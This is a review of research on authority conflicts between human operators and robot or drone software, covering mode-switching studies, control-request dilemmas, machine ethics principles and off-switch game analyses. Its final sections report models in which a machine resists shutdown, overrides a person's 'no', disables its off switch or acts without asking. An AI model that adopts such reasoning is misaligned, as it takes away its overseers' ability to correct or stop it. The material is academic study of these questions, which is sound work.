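Mercier and colleagues take the first experiment as evidence that a conflict is a suitable trigger for reallocating authority. Their software checks the resource graph described earlier for two kinds of conflict. A pre-emption conflict occurs when a non-shareable resource has two users at once, such as an operator and a navigation program both using the steering. A destruction conflict occurs when a resource disappears while a task is using it, as when a battery fails. The second kind is broader than this section's opening definition, because equipment can fail without a clash between agents.

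When the software detects a conflict, it goes through three steps:

1. It looks for a new plan that achieves all the existing goals without changing anyone's authority.
2. If it finds none, it changes some of the authority relations and searches again.
3. If that also fails, it gives up one or more goals.

This order protects the operator's authority as long as changing the plan would be enough. The first experiment showed why a robot might need such a procedure but did not test one, because the robot continued returning to base.

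The second experiment, with 12 participants, was designed to change the operator's behaviour instead of the robot's. The software replaced the video the operator was watching with the message "Battery failure, robot returning to base" for four seconds. Ten of the 12 gave control back immediately. The other two took 26 and 50 seconds, and said they had understood the message but thought they had enough time before the battery ran out.

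This was a great improvement on the first experiment, but the message differed from the original signs in two ways. It covered the video, and it stated the cause and effect together in plain words. The experiment does not show which change mattered more. The answer is important for the drone team, because a drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel 40 metres while its commander could not see the video. A clear message beside the video would be safer if it worked as well.

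### Conflict for control in mobile robots

In mixed-initiative driving, the operator and the software can repeatedly override each other's choice between manual and autonomous modes, a problem known as conflict for control. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) reports this problem with EMICS, a program that changes the driving mode when the robot seems to be making poor progress.

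EMICS compares the robot's speed with the speed that a route planner would recommend for reaching the current destination. The difference at time *t* is the error *e<sub>t</sub>*. To avoid reacting to every brief slowdown, EMICS uses a running average:

*E<sub>t</sub>* = 0.06*e<sub>t</sub>* + 0.94*E*<sub>*t*−1</sub>

EMICS treats an average of roughly 0.07 metres per second as large. If the average is large and the robot isn't reversing, EMICS switches the mode.

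If an operator stops the robot to read a hazard sign, the error is 0.1 metres per second, the highest possible value, and the average passes 0.07 after 20 readings. EMICS then switches to autonomous driving, and the robot heads for its old destination. The operator takes back control to finish reading, the average rises past 0.07 again, and EMICS switches again. Averaging delays the conflict but cannot prevent it, because EMICS has no information about the sign or why the operator wants to read it.

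Chiou and colleagues saw this pattern when 12 people drove a real robot through a university building, looking for hazard signs and stuffed animals that stood in for victims. Runs averaged 9.08 mode switches when only the operator could switch, and 15.08 when EMICS could switch too. EMICS made 3.42 of these, so the operators made about 2.6 more switches per run than they did without it. The extra switches would fit with operators reversing most of EMICS's decisions. Many operators said they generally trusted EMICS but found it intrusive at times.

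EMICS had worked better in an earlier simulation. Participants finished faster with it than when only they could switch modes, although practice may explain part of the difference. They had little reason to leave the planned route in the simulated task, so slow progress was a better sign that they needed help.

### Ranking information about the operator

In *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022) extended EMICS to use information about the operator. Their version, HierEMICS, uses a webcam to estimate whether the operator is looking at the screen. It also estimates the operator's intended destination by assigning each possible destination a probability based on the robot's distance and angle from it. HierEMICS applies its rules in a fixed order of priority.

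| Priority | Information | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attention | If the operator is looking away, keep autonomous driving on. If they are driving manually, switch to autonomous driving if the robot is moving or they are not exploring. |
| 2 | Intent | If the operator is exploring an area of interest manually, do not switch. |
| 3 | Progress | Otherwise, switch if the error is large and the robot is not reversing. |

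An operator who stops to read a sign now keeps control, as long as they are looking at the screen and HierEMICS detects that they are exploring. HierEMICS ranks attention above intent because an operator who looks away from a moving robot could crash it, whatever they were trying to do.

Thirteen people drove a simulated robot through a disaster site with each version. The table gives the averages per run.

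| Measure | EMICS | HierEMICS |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by experimenters | 9.92 | 4.77 |
| Conflicts reported by participants | 9.00 | 3.85 |
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Mode switches | 28.15 | 16.38 |
| Completion time | 283 seconds | 272 seconds |
| Workload score | 43.66 | 40.00 |

The differences in completion time and workload were not statistically significant, but the others were. (The paper prints the *p*-value for collisions as 0.23, but the test statistic corresponds to about 0.023.) Ten of the 13 participants had no collisions with HierEMICS, compared with five with EMICS. Participants blamed most of their collisions on conflicts, which is plausible, since the driving mode could change while they were steering through a narrow gap.

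HierEMICS still produced a conflict about once a minute. Panagopoulos and colleagues added attention and intent at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. HierEMICS also relies on prior knowledge of the area to recognise exploration, so it might not recognise that an operator has stopped for something unexpected, and in a disaster such sightings may matter most.

Later work has continued to seek better information about the operator. *A Supervised Machine Learning Approach to Operator Intent Recognition* (2023) proposes a trained classifier that infers what the operator intends while driving remotely. In *Are you with me?*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) propose a way to detect from team members' dialogue that they understand the task differently. This could reveal a knowledge conflict before it affects how the robot is controlled.

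Another approach is for the human and the software to negotiate over who gets control. Panagopoulos and colleagues describe a scheme by Rothfuß and colleagues in which both sides make concessions as time passes. *Negotiating Control* (2024) proposes a negotiation module that combines a fast learned controller with slower logical rules representing human values. Negotiation lets an operator explain an intention that the software failed to infer, but it takes time and attention that may be scarce during a manoeuvre.

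### When a conflict is useful

Conflicts over the controls caused collisions in these experiments, so reducing them was worthwhile. But the disagreement behind a conflict can be useful, because it may mean that one side has information the other lacks.

Suppose a commander and a drone's software each classify whether a shape is a casualty. The commander is right 90% of the time and the software 80%, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 26% of cases, with the commander right in 18% and the software right in 8%. When they disagree, the chance that the commander is wrong rises from 10% to 31%. The commander is still more likely to be right, but a second look would be worthwhile. If the software did not report its disagreements, the commander would not get this warning.

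Similarly, the two operators who kept driving after the battery message had understood the conflict and judged that they had time to finish. Giving up control immediately would have ended the conflict, but might have prevented an identification that the robot had enough battery to complete.

Tufts University's *Learning from human-robot conflict* reports that Miller, Intriligator and colleagues argue people and robots can benefit from working through minor conflicts. They observe that many conflicts end in coercion, with the robot forcing the person to accept what it offers or the person turning the robot off. They want designers to build in ways to compromise instead. For the drone team, this could mean giving one side control immediately and recording the other side's reason for disagreeing, so that the commander can consider it when there is time.

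### Tool or teammate

In *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) propose that people see an AI system either as an advanced tool or as a humanlike teammate, and that this perception shapes their conflicts with it. The perception may also affect how they respond to a disagreement.

| | Advanced tool | Humanlike teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Typical conflict | A technical disagreement about the task | A personal dispute about relationships, roles or status |
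| Typical reasoning | Formal or quantitative | Competing stories about what is happening and why |
| Trust needed to compromise | Trust in the machine's performance | Trust in its performance and its intentions |
| Way to compromise | Analyse the evidence and methods | Discuss each side's perspective |

Matthews and colleagues illustrate technical conflicts with the Brunswik Lens Model, which represents a judgement as a weighted sum of cues. Suppose a commander judges whether a shape is a living person by giving body heat a weight of 0.7 and movement 0.3, while the software uses 0.4 and 0.6. If the shape scores 0.9 for heat and 0.1 for movement, the commander's total is 0.66 and the software's is 0.42. Comparing the weights shows the source of the disagreement. The team could then average the weights, which would give a total of 0.54, or check which cue has been the better predictor in past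 searches.

Personal disputes are harder to settle. If the planning agent assigns an experienced commander to a minor search, the commander may feel slighted, and averaging numbers would not help. Matthews and colleagues note that people tend to resist a robot's authority because they doubt its legitimacy or fear losing their own autonomy.

Making a robot more talkative can worsen its collaboration with people. In a simulation that Matthews and colleagues describe, participants judged threats in urban scenes with a robot that usually disagreed with them. Some could ask it to justify its views, and some also heard its "inner speech", a spoken account of its reasoning. The researchers expected these features to increase trust and willingness to compromise, but collaboration was worse with them than with a single explanatory message or a statement of good intentions. Matthews and colleagues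 suggest that participants who could converse with the robot saw it as an obstructive teammate, while the others treated it as a fallible tool.

They offered this explanation after seeing an unexpected result, so the study doesn't confirm the theory. Other studies found benefits from inner speech when people worked with a physical robot and had little conflict with it. In an air traffic control simulation, people were more likely to accept advice from artificial agents that were more humanlike but lower in rank. Matthews and colleagues call their theory preliminary and say researchers still need better ways to measure whether someone sees a machine as a tool or a teammate. Without these, researchers could use the theory to explain almost any result by assuming whichever view fits.

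## Control requests as dilemmas

A controllability dilemma is a choice about who gets control of a robot in which no option is clearly better. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn use the term for requests such as a bronze commander asking to steer a drone while it is avoiding another aircraft. Granting the request could cause a collision, but refusing it could mean nobody finds a casualty in time. Ramchurn had earlier put the question as "Let the user fly or not?" in *Towards Responsible Human-Agent Collectives* (2018).

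*Cake, death, and trolleys* (Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues, 2018) defines an ethical dilemma as a choice in which no option is unambiguously preferable on moral grounds. Bjørgen and colleagues collect dilemmas to test how well machines make ethical decisions. Some are easy for people but not for machines. A person knows that baking someone a cake is better than killing them, but a machine has to learn this or be programmed with it.

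Other dilemmas arise only because a machine is making the decision, and their example concerns control. A lorry could prevent some terrorist attacks by taking control from a driver who is about to run into a crowd. But robbers could then stop any such lorry by standing in front of it, and overpower the driver.

Abeywickrama and Ramchurn add that every option in a dilemma causes some harm. That alone doesn't make a choice difficult. If a failing drone can crash either in an empty field or into a crowd, both options cause harm, but the field is clearly better.

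### Conflicts, dilemmas and unavoidable wrongs

An authority conflict needs two agents whose actions or decisions clash, but one agent can face a dilemma. A drone that has lost its radio link and must choose where to crash faces a dilemma without being in conflict with anyone. A commander who steers towards a power line that the drone's software has detected is in conflict with the software, but this is not a dilemma because the drone should clearly turn away.

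AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes a conflict as arising when an agent believes that achieving its goals may depend on another agent compromising. If that belief is false, correcting it may end the conflict. A dilemma can remain even when the team knows all the facts, as when two casualties have equal claims on a single drone and the team has no reason to prefer one.

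Philosophers often use a stricter definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a person in a genuine moral dilemma ought to do each of two things and can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. The person does wrong whatever they choose. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, for example, a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will live. Plato describes a man who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is no longer in his right mind. This isn't a genuine dilemma, because protecting people from harm overrides returning what he borrowed, so the man should keep the weapon.

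Few control requests would be dilemmas in this strict sense. Most are closer to what the encyclopedia calls epistemic conflicts, in which one requirement may well prevail but the person doesn't know which. If the team knew exactly where the other aircraft was heading and what the commander would find on the roof, it would usually be clear who should fly the drone. Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015) describes a similar case, in which a drunk car owner wants to take over the driving because her child urgently needs a hospital. Much of the difficulty is not knowing whether she would crash.

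A request can also bring two agents' duties into conflict. The bronze commander ought to look for casualties, and the drone's software ought to keep the drone away from other aircraft. Only the team as a whole faces a difficult choice, because each agent's own duty is clear. The encyclopedia calls this an interpersonal moral conflict, and notes that even some philosophers who reject genuine dilemmas for a single person accept that such conflicts can occur. A team therefore needs a rule for handling conflicts between its members' duties, even when each member's duties are sensible.

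### Four requests and their rules

Abeywickrama and Ramchurn model four dilemmas between people and machines, each with its own resolution rule.

In the simplest case, a bronze commander asks to steer a drone manually. The drone's software grants the request unless the drone is in its "emergency avoid" state or its battery is too low. A drone enters emergency avoid when it detects an intruder, such as a bird or another drone on a collision course, or when it climbs above its safe altitude of 500 feet. In the model, all agents can observe each other's actions. The commander's state changes from "requesting control" to "in control" only if the drone is not carrying out any action from either of the two emergency states.

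The silver commander may also ask to change the drones' routes, typically when one drone loses contact with the base station. The silver commander stops the team's other drone, which waits on standby, and then asks to give it a new route. The drone's software refuses the request under the same two conditions as a bronze commander's, when the drone is in emergency avoid or has a low battery.

If the silver commander asks the planning agent for the new route, the agent first checks whether the bronze commander responsible for that drone is busy, for example steering it by hand. If so, the agent can decline to replan. This protects a bronze commander who is lowering medical supplies, but it also lets a junior commander hold up a senior one. The rule sets no limit on how long the bronze commander can keep steering. Because the planning agent makes the check, a silver commander who draws the new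 route by hand seems to bypass it.

In the last case, a drone suddenly fails and can reach only two crash sites, a hangar that holds the team's aircraft, critical equipment and stores, or a public car park with many parked vehicles. The drone's software can compare the likely damage, but the silver commander may have reasons that the software has no information about, such as personal property in the hangar. Under the rule, the software requests the silver commander's permission to crash into the hangar. The drone crashes there if the commander agrees, and into the car park if the commander refuses or gives no authorisation.

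This rule gives the decision to someone with a stake in the result. A commander who wants to save the team's equipment can do so by shifting the harm to the car owners, who have no say, and not replying has the same effect. The commander may be the only one who knows that the hangar holds fuel or that a crew is asleep inside, which is a reason to consult them, but the software could ask for those facts without asking for a decision. Asking "Is anyone in the hangar?" would draw on the commander's knowledge while giving less weight to their interest in the equipment.

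### A separate model for weighing harm

For choices between harmful outcomes, Abeywickrama and Ramchurn use a different method. They represent an ethical dilemma as four items, *M* = (*A*, *C*, *u*, *W*):

- *A* is the set of actions open to the drone.
- *C* is the set of consequences. Each action *A<sub>i</sub>* has exactly one consequence, *c*(*A<sub>i</sub>*).
- *u* gives each consequence a whole number, its utility. Zero or more means no harm, and a negative number means some harm.
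- *W* is the set of options, meaning the actions that the chosen ethical principle permits.

The utilitarian principle permits an action *A<sub>j</sub>* if no other action has a better consequence:

*u*(*c*(*A<sub>j</sub>*)) ≥ *u*(*c*(*A<sub>i</sub>*)) for every *i*

The do-no-harm principle permits *A<sub>j</sub>* only if its consequence is harmless:

*u*(*c*(*A<sub>j</sub>*)) ≥ 0

Both principles come from HERA, a software library for robots that reason about ethics, which Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) describe.

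Suppose a drone has been out of contact with its base station for so long that waiting is now dangerous, because nobody knows where it is. The actions below follow Abeywickrama and Ramchurn's example, but the utilities are made up.

| Action | Consequence | Utility | Utilitarian | Do-no-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash into an empty field | Wrecks the drone | −1 | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Keep waiting for contact | Endangers other aircraft | −2 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
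| Crash into a building or vehicle | Damages property | −4 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Crash into a field of animals | Injures animals | −6 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Collide with another aircraft | Damages both and may injure people below | −8 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Crash into people on the ground | Injures people | −10 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The utilitarian principle selects the empty field, which agrees with Abeywickrama and Ramchurn's judgement that the drone should sacrifice itself before waiting too long. If there is no empty field, the principle selects waiting. Every utility is negative, so the do-no-harm principle permits nothing and *W* is empty.

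The engineer can change this result by deciding that losing a drone is not a moral harm and giving it a utility of 0. The do-no-harm principle then permits the crash into the field. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn write a separate list of utilities for each principle, so the result depends on the engineer's numbers as well as the principle.

### When every option is harmful

No such adjustment is plausible in their hardest example. A drone above a football stadium has a few seconds of battery left during a match. It can fall into the stadium, or climb above 500 feet and hit a small passenger aircraft. Both outcomes can harm people, so the do-no-harm principle forbids both. This fits the encyclopedia's definition of a prohibition dilemma, in which every feasible action is forbidden.

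If the drone's software takes no action because both actions are forbidden, the drone falls into the stadium, even if that is the worse outcome. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, propose "do no harm" as a basic element of ethics for robots, especially in healthcare. A care robot can often avoid causing harm by stopping, but a drone without power falls whether or not its software acts.

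The utilitarian principle gives an answer, but it depends on how the engineer treats uncertainty. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn point out that the aircraft might survive the collision. Suppose it carries four people and has a 50% chance of surviving, while a crash into the stadium would certainly kill three. If each death counts as −1, hitting the aircraft scores −2 on average, and the drone should climb. But if the engineer enters the worst case, hitting the aircraft scores −4 and hitting the stadium −3, so the drone should fall into the crowd. The model allows only one consequence per action, so the engineer has to choose between the average and the worst case before the flight. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn plan to include more complex consequences in later work.

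Other definitions of "do no harm" give different results. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022), the principle forbids a plan only if the plan causes something bad. One could argue that if the drone does nothing, the empty battery causes the crash, not the drone. The principle would then permit the drone to fall into the stadium but forbid it to climb into the aircraft.

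The doctrine of double effect, which HERA also includes, might not permit climbing either. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) explains that the doctrine allows a harmful side effect only if the harm is neither intended nor the means to the benefit, and the benefit is significantly greater than the harm. Climbing would save three people but cause an average of two deaths, so it may not meet the last condition.

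If a planner ranks its principles, it still has an option when every plan violates one of them. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes software that selects the plan with the fewest and least serious violations. In its example, an uncrewed aircraft lands on a public road only if no empty field is available. The ETHAN system in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) chooses a plan that violates a principle only if all the alternatives are worse. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a robot could pause and ask people what they think is right when its principles conflict. This would suit the drone choosing between the hangar and the car park if it can stay airborne long enough to get an answer, but not the drone above the stadium.

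### Why the control rules use fixed conditions

Three of the four rules for control requests depend on the state of a drone or a commander, and the fourth requires asking the silver commander. None of them uses utilities. The table lists what each rule takes into account and some of what it leaves out.

| Request | What the rule checks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze commander asks to steer | The drone's state | Why the commander wants control, and whether an alarm is correct |
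| Silver commander asks to reroute | The drone's state | How urgent the new task is |
| Silver commander asks the planning agent for a route | Whether the bronze commander is busy | How important the bronze commander's job is, and how long it will take |
| Drone asks to crash into the hangar | The silver commander's answer | The cost to the car owners, and whether anyone is in the car park |

Speed is one reason to prefer fixed conditions. A drone with an aircraft approaching may have only a second or two to respond to a request. Its software can look up its own state at once, but would need much longer to estimate the value of a closer look at a roof.

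Fixed conditions are also predictable. A bronze commander who knows the rule knows before asking that a request during emergency avoid will fail, and can do something else. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn include this knowledge in their model as a required property. If the answer depended on a calculation, the commander would have to ask to find out, and might get a different answer a few seconds later. If the calculation considered urgency, commanders could also learn to describe every request as urgent, which has no effect under a fixed rule that ignores urgency.

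A refusal based on a fixed condition is easy to explain. A commander who is told "The drone is avoiding an intruder" can understand and check the reason, whereas "Your request scored −3.8" would need an explanation of every number behind the score.

These arguments are strongest when the condition is simple and the software detects it reliably, but they don't show that the designers chose the right conditions. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn say, for example, that tiredness and loss of focus contribute to these dilemmas, and that the mission software should assess commanders' fitness before giving them control. They suggest head-mounted displays that monitor attention. But their rule for manual control checks only the drone, so it would give the joystick to an exhausted commander whenever the drone was in a normal state.

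### The false intruder alarm

Suppose mud on a sensor makes the drone's software detect an aircraft that isn't there. The drone enters emergency avoid and starts to turn away. The bronze commander, the only person who can see on the video that the sky is clear, asks to steer. The software rejects the request because the drone is in emergency avoid. That state also blocks the silver commander from changing the route, so nobody can redirect the drone until its software drops the alarm.

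Let *r* be the probability that an alarm is real. Suppose that giving the commander control gains 6 units if the alarm is false, because they reach a casualty sooner, and loses 8 if it is real, because a collision becomes more likely. If refusing counts as 0, granting the request gains on average

6(1 − *r*) − 8*r* = 6 − 14*r*

This is positive if *r* is below about 43%. If 90% of alarms are real, the software should refuse a commander who knows nothing more. But a commander who can see that the sky is clear might reasonably put *r* at 5%, and granting that request would gain 5.3 units, yet the fixed rule applies equally to both requests.

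Letting commanders overrule every alarm would be much worse. The table compares three rules over 100 alarms, of which 90 are real and 10 are false. In the last row, commanders recognise eight of the false alarms but also wrongly dismiss two real ones.

| Rule | False alarms in which the commander gets control | Real alarms in which the commander gets control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
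| Always grant | 10 | 90 | −660 |
| Grant if the commander judges the alarm false | 8 | 2 | 32 |

The third rule is the best here, but it would be no better than always refusing if commanders dismissed six real alarms. A team could use a simulator to measure how often its commanders make this mistake before deciding how much authority to give them. With these numbers, the fixed rule is a reasonable choice only for a team whose commanders often misjudge alarms.

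The average also assumes that false alarms happen by chance. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn's intruders include malicious ones that try to hit the drone. Someone who wanted to disrupt the search could fly a cheap drone close enough to trigger the alarm and lock out both commanders. Bjørgen and colleagues' lorry has the same weakness, because anyone who knows the condition for taking control from the driver can create that condition.

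The low-battery condition has a similar drawback. A drone that has to land quickly may be unable to tell a clear patch of ground from one with people on it, while its commander can see the difference on the video. The rule blocks manual control when the commander's judgement could be most useful. Refusing still makes sense if the commander wants to continue the search, so it would be better if the software distinguished a request to land from a request to keep flying.

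Fixed conditions can also call for incompatible actions. For example, a drone's nearly empty battery may require it to descend when an intruder flying below requires it not to. *R-HTN* (2026) presents a planner that refuses commands that violate its fixed directives, but leaves to future work a principled way to resolve conflicts between directives.

One remedy is to let the commander challenge the alarm before asking for control. The commander would mark the intruder as false, the software would check the claim against a second sensor, and the drone would leave emergency avoid if the sensor data supported the claim. The request to steer would then succeed under the existing rule, which would stay predictable and easy to explain. The check takes time, during which the drone would have to keep avoiding the supposed intruder.

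Another remedy is to pass doubtful cases to someone else. In AIhub's account, designers would specify in advance which values take priority in which circumstances. If neither value clearly takes priority, the vehicle could defer to a higher authority, such as its passenger or a fleet management system. The drone's software could likewise refuse outright when two sensors confirm an intruder and consult the silver commander when only one does.

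### Does the rule resolve the dilemma?

By definition, no option in a dilemma is clearly better. Designers who write a rule to refuse manual control during every intruder alarm assume that refusal is better each time. If they are right, these requests are not dilemmas. If they are wrong about some of them, the rule still determines what the software does, but it doesn't show that refusing was the better choice.

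Each description fits part of the case. When an intruder is real and seconds away, letting someone else take over the steering is clearly dangerous, and the rule reflects that. When the alarm is doubtful, the designers assumed that a takeover is still dangerous. They may have good reasons, including the need for speed, but those reasons support having a simple rule and don't show that the commander was wrong to ask.

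Weighing outcomes still requires assumptions. The engineer chooses the utilities before the flight, and Abeywickrama and Ramchurn acknowledge that this choice can be biased. To reduce that risk, they want engineers to base the numbers on safety regulations or codes of conduct. Such documents may help engineers rank people above property, but they would still have to decide how a hangar full of rescue equipment compares with forty parked cars.

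The two methods can also give different answers for the same case. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn describe a fifth dilemma, in which a drone from one team asks a drone from the other for its availability and route. Under their control rule, the second drone must answer if the first is in flight, but may conceal its status if the first is on the ground. They note that if they had modelled the case as an ethical dilemma, both the utilitarian and the do-no-harm principles would have forbidden lying. The answer therefore depends on whether the engineer treats the case as a matter of control or ethics, and the model can't be used to determine which it is.

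In Abeywickrama and Ramchurn's approach, the engineer judges from the results of simulations and formal checks whether the model has resolved a dilemma correctly. They accept that this may not be the best solution and call for a stronger metric. An engineer who wrote the rule will tend to judge its answers correct. A team could get more independent evidence by recording each refused request during exercises, checking afterwards whether the alarm was real, and counting how often the commander had been right.

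## When a machine may refuse or override a person

A machine that detects a problem with an order can respond in several ways short of taking over. Suppose a bronze commander orders a drone to fly to a school roof, and the drone's software has detected a power line in the way. The table shows four possible responses.

| Response | What the drone does | What the commander can still do |
|---|---|---|
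| Refuse | Stays where it is and reports the power line | Give another order or ask to steer |
| Delay | Hovers until a second sensor confirms a safe gap, then goes | Wait or cancel the order |
| Do something else | Flies to the roof by a longer route | Object, if the software reports the change |
| Take control | Turns away while the commander is steering towards the line | Nothing, until the software gives the controls back |

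A machine that takes control from a person always overrides that person. A refusal is also an override if it leaves the commander no other way to act, as when a drone withholds joystick control during an intruder alarm. A delay amounts to a refusal if it lasts too long for the action to help, as when a casualty on a roof cannot survive the wait.

Caponetto (2023), in *The pragmatic structure of refusal*, argues that a speaker needs authority to deny someone permission, but not for other kinds of refusal, such as rejecting or declining. On this view, the drone's software needs authority over the flight controls to deny a commander permission to use the joystick, but not to decline to fly to the roof.

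A machine that departs from an order creates a risk if the commander doesn't find out. Briggs, Williams and colleagues warn in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* against robots that appear to accept an order but never carry it out, because people form a false picture of the robot and may stop trusting it. Similarly, if a drone takes a detour without reporting it, the commander may think it flew the direct route safely and send a second drone along that route.

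### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't reach the goal afterwards. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions that would give a machine a reason to let a person switch it off.

In their game, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a person. The robot moves first and can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and waiting. If it defers, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The payoff is *U* if the action goes ahead and 0 if the robot is switched off.

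The argument for deferring has five premises:

1. The robot's only aim is to benefit the person.
2. The robot is uncertain whether the action would do so.
3. The person can tell, and allows the action only if it would.
4. Waiting for the answer costs nothing.
5. The robot has no other way to get the same information.

Asking first loses the robot nothing if the action is good, because the person allows it, and prevents a loss if the action is bad, because the person stops it. Deferring is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot is at all uncertain whether the action is good, even if it puts the probability at 99%.

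The third premise makes the off switch different from an accident. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the shutdown would provide no information about the robot's action, so the robot would have no reason to risk being shut down.

### A person who makes mistakes

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot defers to a person who never errs, the person allows the action only when it is worth +10, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

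Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. The value of deferring is

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

| Error rate *e* | Acting at once | Deferring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | Defer |
| 0.1 | 2 | 5 | Defer |
| 0.3 | 2 | 3 | Defer |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | Equal |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Act at once |

The threshold of 0.4 equals the chance that the robot would be wrong if it acted at once. With equal gains and losses, deferring is better than acting at once as long as the person errs less often than the robot would.

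An overconfident robot will stop deferring to people too early. If it assigns an action a 95% chance of being good when the true figure is 60%, it will ignore anyone who errs more than 5% of the time. With a person who errs 10% of the time, it acts at once and gets an expected payoff of 2, when deferring would have given it 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore want designers to represent uncertainty accurately. They add that a robot with too little confidence is ineffective.

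The threshold changes if the possible harm is greater than the benefit. If the bad outcome is worth −100, acting at once is worth −34, so the best alternative to deferring is to do nothing. Deferring is worth 6 − 46*e*, which is positive only if *e* is below 13%. If the person is less reliable than that, the robot should drop the action without asking.

Waiting also lowers the payoff in a real mission. With a loss of 3 units, deferring in the original example is worth 3 − 10*e* and beats acting at once only if *e* is below 10%. Scerri and colleagues faced the same trade-off when deciding how long a software assistant should wait for its user.

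Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic error model, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. The chance of an error is 1/(1 + exp(|*U*|/*β*)), where |*U*| is the size of the stakes and a higher *β* means a less reliable person. With *β* = 5, a person errs 12% of the time when the stakes are 10 units but 45% of the time when they are 1 unit. In the example, the robot should therefore ask about the larger decision but not the smaller one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of human error and any robot beliefs.

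Some people should not have access to a machine's off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to let the toddler switch the car off.

### Listening without obeying

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a low rate of human error can give a machine reason to stop deferring. In one example, a software assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel whose value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking a user who always answers correctly is worth 40.5, because it avoids bookings with negative value. If more than about 1.2% of the user's answers are misleading, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

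Neth also separates deferring from learning, since a machine can value a person's opinion without being willing to obey it. An assistant that hears the answer and then makes its own choice can never expect to do worse by listening, provided that listening is free and it reasons in the standard way. But if 2% of answers are misleading, it would book the hotel even after hearing "no", because it would attribute the refusal to error.

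This weakens the case for uncertainty as a safety measure. The approach was attractive because designers would not have to specify a person's values correctly in advance. Neth points out that if answers can mislead, designers have to get the robot's initial beliefs right instead, which may be just as hard. For the drone team, the argument supports a fixed duty to stop when a commander says so, at least where stopping is safe, regardless of the software's estimate of the commander's error rate.

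The fifth premise can also fail, because a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that a machine's deference depends on how information reaches it and on how well calibrated its uncertainty is.

### When each side has different information

A person can reason perfectly but lack information that the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a software assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. The four combinations of versions are equally likely, and the table shows the value of running the code in each.

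| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without saying which code it has, the user should approve only on version 2.0, for an average value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs the version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the version 2.0 code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. In the best arrangement, therefore, the assistant makes some decisions without the user, even though the user never makes a mistake.

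If the assistant could report which code it had, the user could approve only the two matching combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. Partial communication never worsens the expected result, but it can make the assistant defer less.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a case where asking the operator wouldn't help because the operator wouldn't recognise the question as a warning. A warehouse robot detects that a shelf bracket will give way if it retrieves an item at high speed. This would lose 840 units on average, whereas the same action with a sound bracket would gain 430. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so they would expect the retrieval to gain 0.7 ×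 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 units and would approve it if asked. Asking also carries a penalty of 100 units, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

The failure disappears if both sides understand a question to mean that the robot has found a hazard. For the drone team, this suggests that "Power line 15 metres ahead. Shall I continue?" is a better message than "Shall I continue?" alone, because it gives the commander the fact the decision depends on. Tong's robot can only proceed or ask, so the model does not cover a robot that refuses on its own.

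### What obedience costs

The off-switch game covers a single veto. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives a series of orders and learns from them what the person values. They define obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and the autonomy advantage as

E[value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action]

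A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, because its action is always the one the person ordered. It therefore repeats every mistake the person makes. Milli and colleagues prove that complete obedience is the best policy only if the person always gives the best order. Otherwise, a robot with a correct model of the person can do better by sometimes following what it has learned about the person's preferences instead of the order.

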